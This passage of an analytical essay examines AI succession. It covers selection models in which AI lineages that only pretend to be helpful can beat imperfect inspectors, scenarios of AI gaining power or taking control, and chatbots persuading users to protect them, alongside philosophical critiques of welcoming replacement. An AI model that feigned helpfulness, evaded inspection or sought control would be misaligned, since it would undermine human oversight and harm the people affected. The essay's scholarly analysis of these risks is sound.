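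Suppose shocks come in 5 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources. If people always tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones and the lineage cannot restore itself, f is 0.5. If the lineage has a tenth of the human capacity for restoration, f falls to about 0.41. If people's accuracy also drops to 80 per cent, f falls to 0.025. In this example, sorting systems accurately matters even more than keeping AI dependent.

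Partial alignment may not be enough for humans to survive. In the model, aligned actions raise human population growth, self-directed actions lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If a self-directed action does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, and the influence of AI has no upper limit, at least a third of actions must be aligned for humans to survive. With perfect accuracy and q at 0.1, 41 per cent of actions are aligned and both populations grow. With q at 0.2, 31 per cent are aligned and the human population eventually dies out. Both results assume that AI can multiply faster than people even without human help.

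If AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive humans to extinction in this model. As people become fewer, they can repair less, so each shock removes more AI systems and the pressure on people eases. Butler was right about this case. If AI can restore itself, the feedback can run the other way, since a shrinking human population has less help to offer and AI gains less by earning it. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this kind from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of them, alignment rose enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing.

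Rewards in normal times improve the outlook. Full alignment is best for a lineage when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. With accuracy (s) of 90 per cent and a cost (c) of 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of rewards in place of kinship.

Punishment is less dependable. In one worked example, it favoured honest compliance only when it cut the copying of systems judged unhelpful by between 12 and 56 per cent. Smaller cuts left unhelpful systems with an advantage, while larger cuts favoured systems that only appeared helpful, because inspectors sometimes punished honest systems by mistake but never punished the pretenders.

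The likelihood of coexistence depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose, assuming no rewards and no self-restoration by AI. Alignment was high enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. When they chose more favourable ranges for the frequency of shocks, the cost of helping, people's accuracy and the share of alignment that survival requires, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. They warn that neither figure is a probability of what will happen.

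Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that self-directed AI harms people, so its results are not evidence that such AI would be harmful. It also treats willingness to check on AI as an inherited trait, which dies out if checking burdens those who do it while everyone shares the benefit. Real people can learn to check, or pass a law that makes everyone pay for inspectors.

The model also usually assumes that AI behaviour shifts immediately to whatever selection favours. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after human control ends, it typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years. People would have a long time to change the rules, if they still had the power to do so.

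### Merger into one evolutionary individual

Some partners become so dependent on each other that they stop being separate organisms. Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. In what biologists call a major evolutionary transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole, and selection then acts on the whole. The partners may be relatives, like the cells that formed the first animals, or unrelated, like the archaeon and the bacterium.

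The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and AI devices could soon begin such a transition without anyone altering human genes. He starts from the idea that a rule imposed from outside can turn a loose group into a unit of selection.

An experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and one green, shows how a selection rule can make success depend on a mixture that neither strain could produce alone. Researchers grew 60 mixed communities. Every two days, they used each of the 30 most evenly mixed communities to start two new ones and discarded the rest. Mixed communities still survived after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the 30 at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every community.

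For humans and AI, the rule could be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to have its contents copied to their child's device. Families would then differ in their combinations of person and AI, children would inherit both parts, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others. Rainey worries that a state or religious group could use such a system to plant its own aims in every device.

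Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 opinion piece for PNAS. They suggest that humans might provide energy and reproduction while AI serves as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that people could become components of a larger entity that AI coordinates. Both biologists present this as a possibility that they think institutions could steer.

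Heavy use of AI is not evidence of such a merger. The relevant evidence concerns how human–AI pairs reproduce:

| What a merger requires | Evidence that would support it | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Human–AI pairs differ in lasting ways | Partly met, as assistants store different information about each user |
| Heredity | A child's AI resembles the parents' AI more than a stranger's | Weak, as most children get whichever model a company currently sells |
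| Differences in fitness | Some pairings lead to more child pairs than others | Unknown, though AI already influences whom people meet |
| Mutual dependence | Neither partner can survive without the other | One-sided, as AI needs people but people can live without AI |

The last row's criterion comes from *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, which says that units bound together in this way typically lose the ability to exist alone. Heredity would be the hardest to establish, because children resemble their parents for many other reasons. Researchers could compare children who received a copy of their parents' AI with similar children who received a copy of a stranger's. If the two groups' lives turned out alike, the parents' AI would be contributing little to the resemblance.

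Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that today's large language models broadly fit a different description, in which they persist, absorb information and change the conditions in which people live, but no combination of human and AI reproduces. The paper sets out how one might recognise a merger but does not predict one. Researchers also dispute whether the concept of a transition in individuality suits human affairs. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions without becoming individuals in the evolutionary sense. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI pair could evolve as a unit without becoming a single mind.

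Selection among families would also be slow, because it depends on human reproduction. A combination with a 10 per cent advantage would need about 2,400 years to spread this way, though a law could put an inherited AI into every family within one generation. Lo and Zhao estimate that developers might replace the underlying model 25 to 120 times in a single human generation, so parents would have to pass on something that outlasts any one model, such as memories and settings.

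Companies could merge with AI much faster, even though most now grow instead of reproducing. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Rainey thinks competition could then favour the combinations that copy themselves most reliably, and that these firms would select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Evidence for this would be new firms that resemble the firm their AI came from more than they resemble other competitors, and that pass this resemblance on to their own copies.

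Estep recommends merger as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. He defines merger broadly enough to count language models as an early stage of it, because they learn from human writing. He also suggests joining the major AI systems into one. That would end natural selection among them, because the combined system would have no rivals, but it would also leave no independent system to turn to if the combined one went wrong.

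The history of the cell only partly supports his hedge. The bacterium that became mitochondria has had surviving descendants for more than a billion years, but they lost most of its genes, and the nucleus, which descends from the archaeon, now controls the cell. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them, because selection generally doesn't favor a partner for having come first.

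## Testing the step from what will happen to what should happen

Step 6 of the argument is that succession by AI would be acceptable, or good. Some people hold this view because they believe succession is coming anyway. Richard Sutton's version is the easiest to examine, because he set out his forecast premise by premise before saying how people should feel about it.

### Sutton's forecast and his welcome

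In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

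Sutton thought all four premises were "clear and sure to happen", and concluded that control will pass to AI or to AI-augmented people. None of the premises is about value, and Sutton said that some of the possible outcomes are bad.

Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his forecast that it will happen. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would count building a mind as a great success for science. He also takes "the point of view of the universe" and divides its history into great stages, from dust to stars, then living things, then designed beings. He told Patel that people can choose whether to feel pride or horror at this. He is less careful in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, where he draws a recommendation directly from a forecast. He calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which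 case" people should embrace it with courage and pride.

### Testing the four premises

The third premise is the most secure. Nothing we know of limits intelligence to the human level, and AI already outperforms people in many fields.

The second premise is less secure, but the forecast hardly depends on it, because developers can build capable systems without understanding them. Sutton's case for welcoming designed minds does depend on it, because he celebrates them for being understood by their designers, whereas parents can make a child without knowing how intelligence works. Developers cannot fully explain the abilities that training produces in today's language models, so these models don't qualify for his praise. Sutton considers language models a dead end and expects something better to replace them, but in that case his praise applies to systems that nobody has built.

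The fourth premise is that intelligence leads to power. Among people the two are only loosely linked, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries. A common argument for the premise compares humans with gorillas, whose fate depends on what we do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison leaves out which abilities would give a machine power over people who oppose it. A forecaster has to explain how AI would gain power, for example through the gradual handover of work and decisions that Kulveit and Estep describe.

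Blaise Agüera y Arcas raised a different objection when he debated Sutton in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. The giant mammals that humans drove to extinction are a counterexample. Besides, the fourth premise is about who holds power, which humans could lose without being exterminated.

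The first premise is true, but countries can cooperate against one danger without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was easier than giving up advanced AI would be, because manufacturers could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose great wealth and military strength, so the protocol shows only that rivals can sometimes cooperate.

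### Does "inevitable" follow?

The best argument for calling succession inevitable is that a ban has to hold every year, because a developer needs to succeed only once. Any fixed yearly chance of success, however small, becomes a near certainty over enough years. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds an AI system that takes control. The chance that nobody has done so after 50 years is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. If an international agreement cuts the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the figure after 50 years is 78 per cent, but after 500 years it is again about 8 per cent.

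But the yearly chance might not stay fixed. Suppose it starts at 0.5 per cent and then shrinks by a hundredth of its value every year, as inspectors get better at their work. The yearly chances then add up to 0.5, and the probability that succession never happens is about e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. The claim that succession is inevitable therefore requires another premise, that people will not keep getting better at prevention, and Sutton does not argue for it. Even if succession were certain within 500 years, postponing it that long would matter a great deal to everyone who lived in the meantime.

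An announcement in November 2026 provides some evidence on whether people can delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

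Anthropic voluntarily slowed one part of its work, and Amodei said so publicly less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. This counts against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice. Others also wanted a slower pace. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers called for the United States to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter.

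Delaying pretraining achieves very little by itself, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is slightly too low. Each day's wait before pretraining therefore delays those capabilities by one to two hours. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company was between training runs anyway, in which case it would have given up even less.

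Repeated delays would have more effect than a single one because they slow every round of improvement. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

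Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not manage this alone because its lead over China is much shorter. He wants a pause followed by negotiations. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That worry supports Sutton's first premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic tries to lead its rivals towards safer practices by competing at the frontier, which also encourages them to go faster. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the forecast, in which one company acting alone can hardly delay succession. There is little evidence about what governments could achieve together, because they have not tried a joint slowdown.

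The forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. People who are told that they cannot coordinate may be less likely to try. If every company believes that its rivals will continue whatever it does, each has a reason to continue, and an agreement that might have worked is never made.

### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose Sutton's forecast is correct. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality often begin with what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be the case. Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that no set of purely factual premises can establish a conclusion about what people ought to do. Sutton's abstract needs a value premise to make it valid:

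- AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe.
- People should embrace every inevitable step in the development of the universe.
- Therefore people should embrace AI.

The second line is hard to believe, because an event can be a stage in the development of the universe without giving anyone a reason for pride. For example, in roughly a billion years the Sun will be bright enough to dry up the oceans, and that is far more certain than succession.

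If nothing could prevent succession, trying to prevent it would waste effort, and people might be happier accepting it, as many accept that they will die. But people can accept death without thinking it good, and doctors still try to postpone it. If people can influence when AI takes over or what kind of AI it is, they need to know which outcomes are better, and they cannot learn that from the forecast.

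Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", tried to connect evolution to value. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that good conduct is more highly evolved, meaning that it does more to lengthen and enrich the lives of the person acting, their children and everyone else. He expected evolution to produce a peaceful society in which people enjoyed helping one another. But he also held that life is worth preserving only if it contains more pleasure than pain. He did not derive that judgement from evolution, so even his theory depended on a separate premise about value.

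The biologist T. H. Huxley attacked this way of thinking in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He agreed that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist. He also thought "survival of the fittest" misled people because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

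Huxley concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence instead of imitating it. His examples don't justify so general a conclusion. Goodness and success do not always conflict, since helping relatives, or others who may return the help, can be an advantage. The critic Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* that if people fought all of nature, they might lose. He may have been right, but their defeat would not show that they were wrong to resist.

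In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore gave the mistake its usual name, the naturalistic fallacy, and accused Spencer of coming close to it. Moore thought it was an error to define "good" as a natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved, because we can still sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. Someone who knows that a man is a bachelor cannot sensibly ask whether he is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. But someone who knows that AI is more evolved than humans can still ask whether it is good, so "more evolved" does not mean "good".

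Moore's test doesn't rule out that goodness is a natural property, because two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Chemists had evidence for that, and anyone who claims that goodness is evolutionary success would need comparable evidence. They would also have to accept that Huxley's lichens were better than the trees they replaced.

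### Blind fish and simplified parasites

Huxley's lichens were imaginary, but evolution has removed abilities in many real species. Mexican tetras that live in rivers have normal eyes, but some populations of the species have lived in dark caves for thousands of generations and are blind. Their embryos begin to form eyes, which then waste away. Eyes and the brain tissue that processes sight use energy but are useless in total darkness, so a fish that uses less energy on them can leave more offspring. Genetic drift may also have contributed, because selection no longer removed mutations that damaged sight.

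Parasites can lose much more. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives in crabs. Its swimming larva is much like that of other barnacles, but the adult female has no limbs, shell or gut, and grows through the crab's body like the roots of a plant. The parasites in Tierra similarly lost their copying procedure and had to use their hosts'. If selection ever acted freely on AI systems, the winners could be small programs that need little computing power and take it from other systems, and few successionists would want to leave the universe to them.

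The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that existed three billion years ago, and defenders of evolutionary progress can cite this in support of their view. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how it could happen without any push towards complexity. Life began close to the simplest form possible, so lineages had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. Even random changes would then produce some complex organisms, while most stayed simple, as bacteria have. And even if evolution did inherently tend towards complexity, we would still have to ask whether complexity is good.

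### Valuing intelligence directly

A successionist can accept everything Hume, Huxley and Moore said and still hold that intelligence or complexity is valuable in itself, using evolution only to predict that there will soon be more of it. This is the best reply to the charge of confusing fitness with worth, because it states the value premise openly. Sigal Samuel's definition, which Torres quotes, similarly describes successionists as people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, which is different from being better at spreading.

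One way to test whether someone really holds this position is to ask whether it would be good for humanity to be replaced by machines that were less intelligent than we are but copied themselves faster. Anyone who says yes values winning and has to explain why. Otherwise, they cannot use the fact that AI will win as a reason to welcome it. They need evidence that the winners will have the qualities they value, and they should be willing to oppose a successor that lacks them.

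Intelligence alone is a doubtful choice of what to value. Sutton told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, a more intelligent torturer is better at torturing, so how good more intelligence is depends on the goals it serves. Complexity is a doubtful choice too. One standard measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it, and by that measure a long string of random digits is about as complex as a string of that length can be.

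A successionist also has to explain why humans should give way. Someone who values intelligence can also value people and want both to exist. In the 2023 debate, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. If these systems have interests of their own, that is a serious reason to give them some freedom, but humans could do so without letting them govern.

In support of succession, Sutton told Patel that things are bad now and that humanity's record is poor, and he warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". Patel answered that many Russians wanted change before the Bolshevik Revolution, and that they had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This principle is sensible, but it limits how far he can welcome succession. If succession is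 inevitable, it will also happen to people who object, which would count against it by his own standard.

### Did evolution bias the judges?

Successionists can also turn evolution against the people who oppose them. Humans believe that humanity should continue, but natural selection would have produced that belief whether or not it was true, because ancestors who did not care about their own survival or their children's left few descendants. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

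- Evolution explains why we hold a certain belief about value.
- Evolution does not track the truth about value.
- Therefore the belief is unjustified.

The conclusion of a debunking argument is that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. A belief that someone picked by tossing a coin is unjustified but may be true. Debunking the belief that humanity should continue would therefore not show that humanity should end.

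The argument also applies to much more than a successionist might want. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies it to human values in general. Her target is realism, the view that some truths about value hold whatever anyone feels or thinks. She lists judgements that nearly all cultures share, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. Each would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they sometimes ought to kill another male's offspring.

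Street then asks the realist how selection and the truth about value are related. If they are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck. Careful reflection would not solve this problem, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced them all.

The realist may say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that it is a worse explanation than the hypothesis that people who cared about their children were more likely to have descendants simply because they looked after them. The simpler hypothesis explains the same facts without supposing that independent truths about value exist. Street therefore rejects realism and concludes that value ultimately depends on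 the attitudes of those who value things.

Street's argument weakens the case for successionism as much as the case against it. Admiration for intelligence probably evolved too, since clever allies were useful. Sutton's suggestion that people could see AI systems as their offspring appeals to parental feeling, which is one of Street's main examples of a tendency that selection produced.

A successionist might reply that only loyalty to one's own species is suspect, while impartial concern for all minds comes from reason. The philosopher Peter Singer defends utilitarianism in a similar way. Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own garden. A critic tells him that his garden is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if concern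 for our own kind is unjustified because it evolved, extending it to machines does not justify it.

Rejecting realism about value does not help the successionist either. If value depends on the attitudes of valuers, most people's wish for humanity to continue counts directly, even though evolution produced it. There would be no verdict from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no attitudes. Successionists would still have their own preferences, and an AI system might have preferences too, but successionists could not claim that the rest of humanity was overlooking a fact independent of anyone's attitudes.

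Many philosophers reject Street's argument. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. Evolution gave us brains that can do mathematics, but we believe a theorem because we can follow the proof, and we might recognise ethical reasons in a similar way. Kahane suggests that if evolution explains only some of our values, we should lower our confidence in each value according to how much evolution influenced it. The wish to survive would then lose a good deal of support. But a case for humanity need not rest on that wish, since it can also appeal to fairness or to the harm that replacement would do to people who never agreed to it.

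### Why successionist ideas may spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that ideas often spread because they relieve mental tension, whether or not they are true, and he suspects that successionism is one of them. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will surpass them at what they do best, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves these tensions by portraying the builders as heroes, the change as inevitable and the future as good.

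Kulveit thinks such an ideology can arise without anyone inventing it on purpose. People recombine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against prejudice and faith in progress, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better. AI systems may spread some of these ideas too, because chatbots that claim to be conscious can persuade their users to protect them.

Successionism could be true even if Kulveit is right about why it spreads. Comforting beliefs can be correct, as a doctor's report that a lump is harmless often is. The same kind of explanation can also be used against other views. Kulveit mentions that people relieve the same tension by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that the good side should build AI first. An opponent of succession might take comfort in believing that humans are irreplaceable. His account does show that successionism's popularity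 among AI developers is poor evidence for it, and that a person who believes it only because it is soothing has no good reason to believe it.

Kulveit's account is a hypothesis, and he reports no measurements. If it is right, successionism should be most common among people who work closely with the development of advanced AI. But these people also know more about AI, which might explain their views just as well. Researchers could compare developers with outside experts who know as much about AI, or question the same people before and after they join an AI company. If people moved toward successionism after joining, without having learned anything new about AI, that would support Kulveit's account.

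Kulveit does believe that successionism is false, but for separate reasons. Most people want their children to inherit the future. Nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to risk destroying them by mistake, and a wiser humanity could still choose a successor later. He also notes that successionists often argue that some form of succession might one day be good, and then write as if they had shown that the form most likely to arrive would be good. To show this, they would have to say what makes a successor good and demonstrate that the systems companies are building will have it.

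## Asking what a good successor would have to keep

To say whether a successor would be good, we need some idea of what makes a life good. Most philosophical theories of this fall into four families. They tend to agree about people, since someone with friends, interesting work and good health usually does well on all of them, but they can disagree sharply about machines.

### Four accounts of a good life

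Hedonists hold that a life is good to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, a good successor would need feelings, and mostly pleasant ones. Selection doesn't guarantee either. Pleasure and pain probably evolved because they steer behaviour, but a species can succeed whatever the balance between them. A female cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population about two of her young live to breed. If young fish can suffer, a thriving species may contain more pain than pleasure. An AI system might also steer its behaviour with numbers alone and feel nothing.

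On the desire account, a life goes well when the one living it gets what they want. The results of selection look best by this standard, because an agent that wanted only to copy itself, and succeeded, would have everything it wanted. Many people see that as a reason to doubt the account. Its defenders often reply that what counts is what we would want if we were well informed, but a well-informed agent might still want only to copy itself.

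Objective-list theories say that some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis lists knowledge, play, friendship and the experience of beauty among these goods. Selection would keep the goods that, on balance, help agents survive and reproduce. Knowledge usually helps. Friendship helps where agents need allies they cannot constantly check, and play helps where the young have to learn by trying things out. An AI system that starts work fully trained has no childhood in which to learn through play.

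The fourth account, perfectionism, goes back to Aristotle. On this view, a good life consists of developing and exercising one's capacities, especially those central to the kind of being one is. AI systems might do better than people by this standard, since they could develop abilities that no human has. But selection can also remove capacities that hinder reproduction more than they help it, as it probably did with the eyes of cave fish. And if the capacities that matter are those typical of a kind, a program that can only copy itself would have a perfect life by copying itself. To avoid that result, a perfectionist has to say which capacities are worth having, which makes the theory much like an objective list.

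### Whether a successor would be conscious

A being is conscious, as the word is used here, if it has experiences. Hedonism requires a successor to be conscious because pleasure has to be felt. Several items on Finnis's list, including friendship and the experience of beauty, seem to require consciousness too. It is less clear whether the other two accounts do. A chess program wants to win in some thin sense, but many philosophers doubt that this kind of wanting gives it a life that can go well or badly.

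Nobody knows whether an AI system could be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so the right program would be conscious on any hardware. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends instead on our nature as living organisms, and that AI is therefore unlikely to become conscious on its current trajectory. He thinks conscious AI would be more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

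Others doubt AI consciousness because they think consciousness requires autopoiesis, the process by which an organism continually builds and maintains itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees no reason why it should. His *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* also describes an AI system that would have a minimal form of autopoiesis, so engineers might be able to meet the requirement even if the doubters are right about it. We can't find out whether a language model is conscious by asking it, because it has learned from human descriptions of experience and could produce similar ones whether or not it was conscious.

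The uncertainty is a reason to wait. Suppose human civilisation has a value of 100, and a proposed successor would be worth 1,000 if conscious and nothing if not. Someone who puts the chance of consciousness at 30 per cent gets an expected value of 300 for replacing humanity now, more than the 100 from carrying on. But suppose researchers could answer the question within a century. People who waited would step aside only for a conscious successor, so the expected value of waiting is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100, or 370. Waiting is therefore better than immediate replacement even if people are treated as replaceable, which many would reject. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any losses from the delay.

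### Bostrom's civilisation without inhabitants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed consciousness and selection together in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described two futures in which intelligence and technology keep advancing while the things we care about disappear. He was arguing against the belief that evolution will keep producing more of what we value because it has done so in the past.

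In the first, people have uploaded their minds to computers, as in Hanson's economy of copied minds. An upload that is poor at arithmetic can hire a specialist program to do it, and later do the same for planning, memory or conversation. The upload becomes more competitive each time it swaps part of its mind for a cheaper or better standard part, and parts with a common format are the easiest to swap. Eventually, there may be only a network of modules trading services, with no complete person in it. If consciousness depended on how the original mind was organized, it would have vanished without anyone choosing to end it.

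Such a society could be richer and more complex than ours and contain nobody who benefits from it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared it to "a Disneyland without children". He thought this outcome might be avoided if the most efficient arrangement turned out to be something like a human mind, but that we have no good reason to count on that.

In the second future the agents are conscious, but they do nothing except work. Humans joke, dance, make art and talk with friends, probably in part because these habits helped our ancestors. Some may have served as displays that took resources to produce, like a peacock's tail, and so showed that a person had ability to spare. Agents that could inspect one another's code would have less need for such displays. If play and friendship no longer helped agents spread, agents that put all their resources into spreading would outcompete those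 that put some into play and friendship.

Even a small difference in spending can let one lineage displace another. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources, and each earns a yearly surplus of 10 per cent of what it owns. The first reinvests all of its surplus and grows by 10 per cent a year. The second reinvests 90 per cent, spends the rest on music and friends, and grows by 9 per cent. The first lineage's yearly advantage is 1.10/1.09, a selection coefficient of about 0.009, and the second lineage's share falls from half of all resources to 1 per cent in about 500 years. If each lineage's yearly surplus equalled everything it owned, which is conceivable for agents that can copy themselves, the fall would take about 90 years.

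The falling share does harm only if something limits the total. With room to expand, the musical lineage would own far more after five centuries than it began with. If the total had been fixed from the start, the lineage would own a fiftieth of what it began with.

Patience might also remove the disadvantage. Carl Shulman pointed out in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) that agents who want a happy future can expand first and enjoy themselves later. During the expansion they would reinvest everything, and so grow as fast as rivals who spend nothing on enjoyment. This is a strong reply to Bostrom, provided that the agents still want to enjoy themselves after centuries of waiting and that nobody can take their property once they start.

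### Global coordination and its dangers

Bostrom concluded that if unrestrained competition favours joyless agents, the only remedy may be to coordinate globally to change which agents have the advantage. He calls a world order with a single decision-making power at the top a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone helped to enforce. In the example, a singleton could require every lineage to spend at least a tenth of its surplus on something other than growth. All would then grow by 9 per cent, and music would no longer be a handicap.

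The rule has to apply to everyone. A lineage that escaped it while holding 1 per cent of all resources would hold half of them after about 500 years. That would give the authorities time to notice, but at the faster growth rate they would have only about 90 years.

A power that can enforce such a rule everywhere can also abuse its position. A tyrannical singleton would have no rivals to bring it down, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. A well-meaning one could make a mistake and never discover it, because there would be no neighbouring society that had done things differently. It would also have to decide which activities count as living well, which the four accounts disagree about. Weaker measures might be enough. If the law reliably protected what the musical lineage already owned, that lineage could go on playing however large the others became.

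### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts that humanity could build a bad successor and tries to describe a good one. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it determine the future of life instead of humanity. He has asked AI researchers for their own criteria in a series of podcast interviews, ending with The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*.

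Faggella's two main requirements are consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Schwitzgebel uses the word more narrowly. At the symposium described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel heard Faggella compare consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and ask whether we should keep hold of the flame if AI could carry it much further.

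The first criterion rules out Bostrom's uninhabited society, and the second rules out a successor that fills the universe with copies of one contented mind. But a conscious, endlessly inventive tyrant would meet both, and so might Bostrom's joyless workers if they kept inventing new kinds of drudgery. Faggella's definition also requires moral value, which should exclude the tyrant, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what "moral" means. There is also no accepted test for consciousness, so no company could show that its system met even the first criterion. Anyone who takes the criteria seriously therefore has a reason to oppose handing control to the systems being built now.

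Shapiro asks by what standard humanity counts as inferior or unworthy, and adds that even a superior being would not have a right to take over the cosmos just because it was superior. The second point holds whatever the answer to the first question.

### Are AI systems our children?

Moravec called intelligent machines our progeny, and Sutton suggests that people could see them as offspring. The comparison appeals because many parents hope their children will surpass them. How far it supports succession depends on what makes us content to leave the world to our children.

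One reason is that children share many of our values. They inherit human emotions and grow up among people who spend years correcting them, so even a rebellious daughter usually cares about things her parents recognise. Language models learn from human writing instead. For that reason, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in them even if no humans did. But one can learn from writing what people value without coming to value it, as a fraudster may understand trust very well and still exploit it.

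In fairness to Sutton, children's values change too. Many Europeans of 1700 would have been appalled by their descendants' views on religion and marriage, but we do not think they had a right to prevent those views. Demanding that a successor share all our present opinions would be a mistake. In an article, the research group Forethought similarly worries that AI systems could lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century. It argues that if people do hand over control, it should be to systems that reflect carefully on ethics and revise their views, and it warns against letting amoral profit-maximisers take most of the world's resources.

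Consent is a greater difficulty. A couple who have a child decide mainly for their own household, and their neighbours lose nothing. Developers who build a successor to humanity decide for eight billion people, most of whom, like the neighbours, have no part in the decision.

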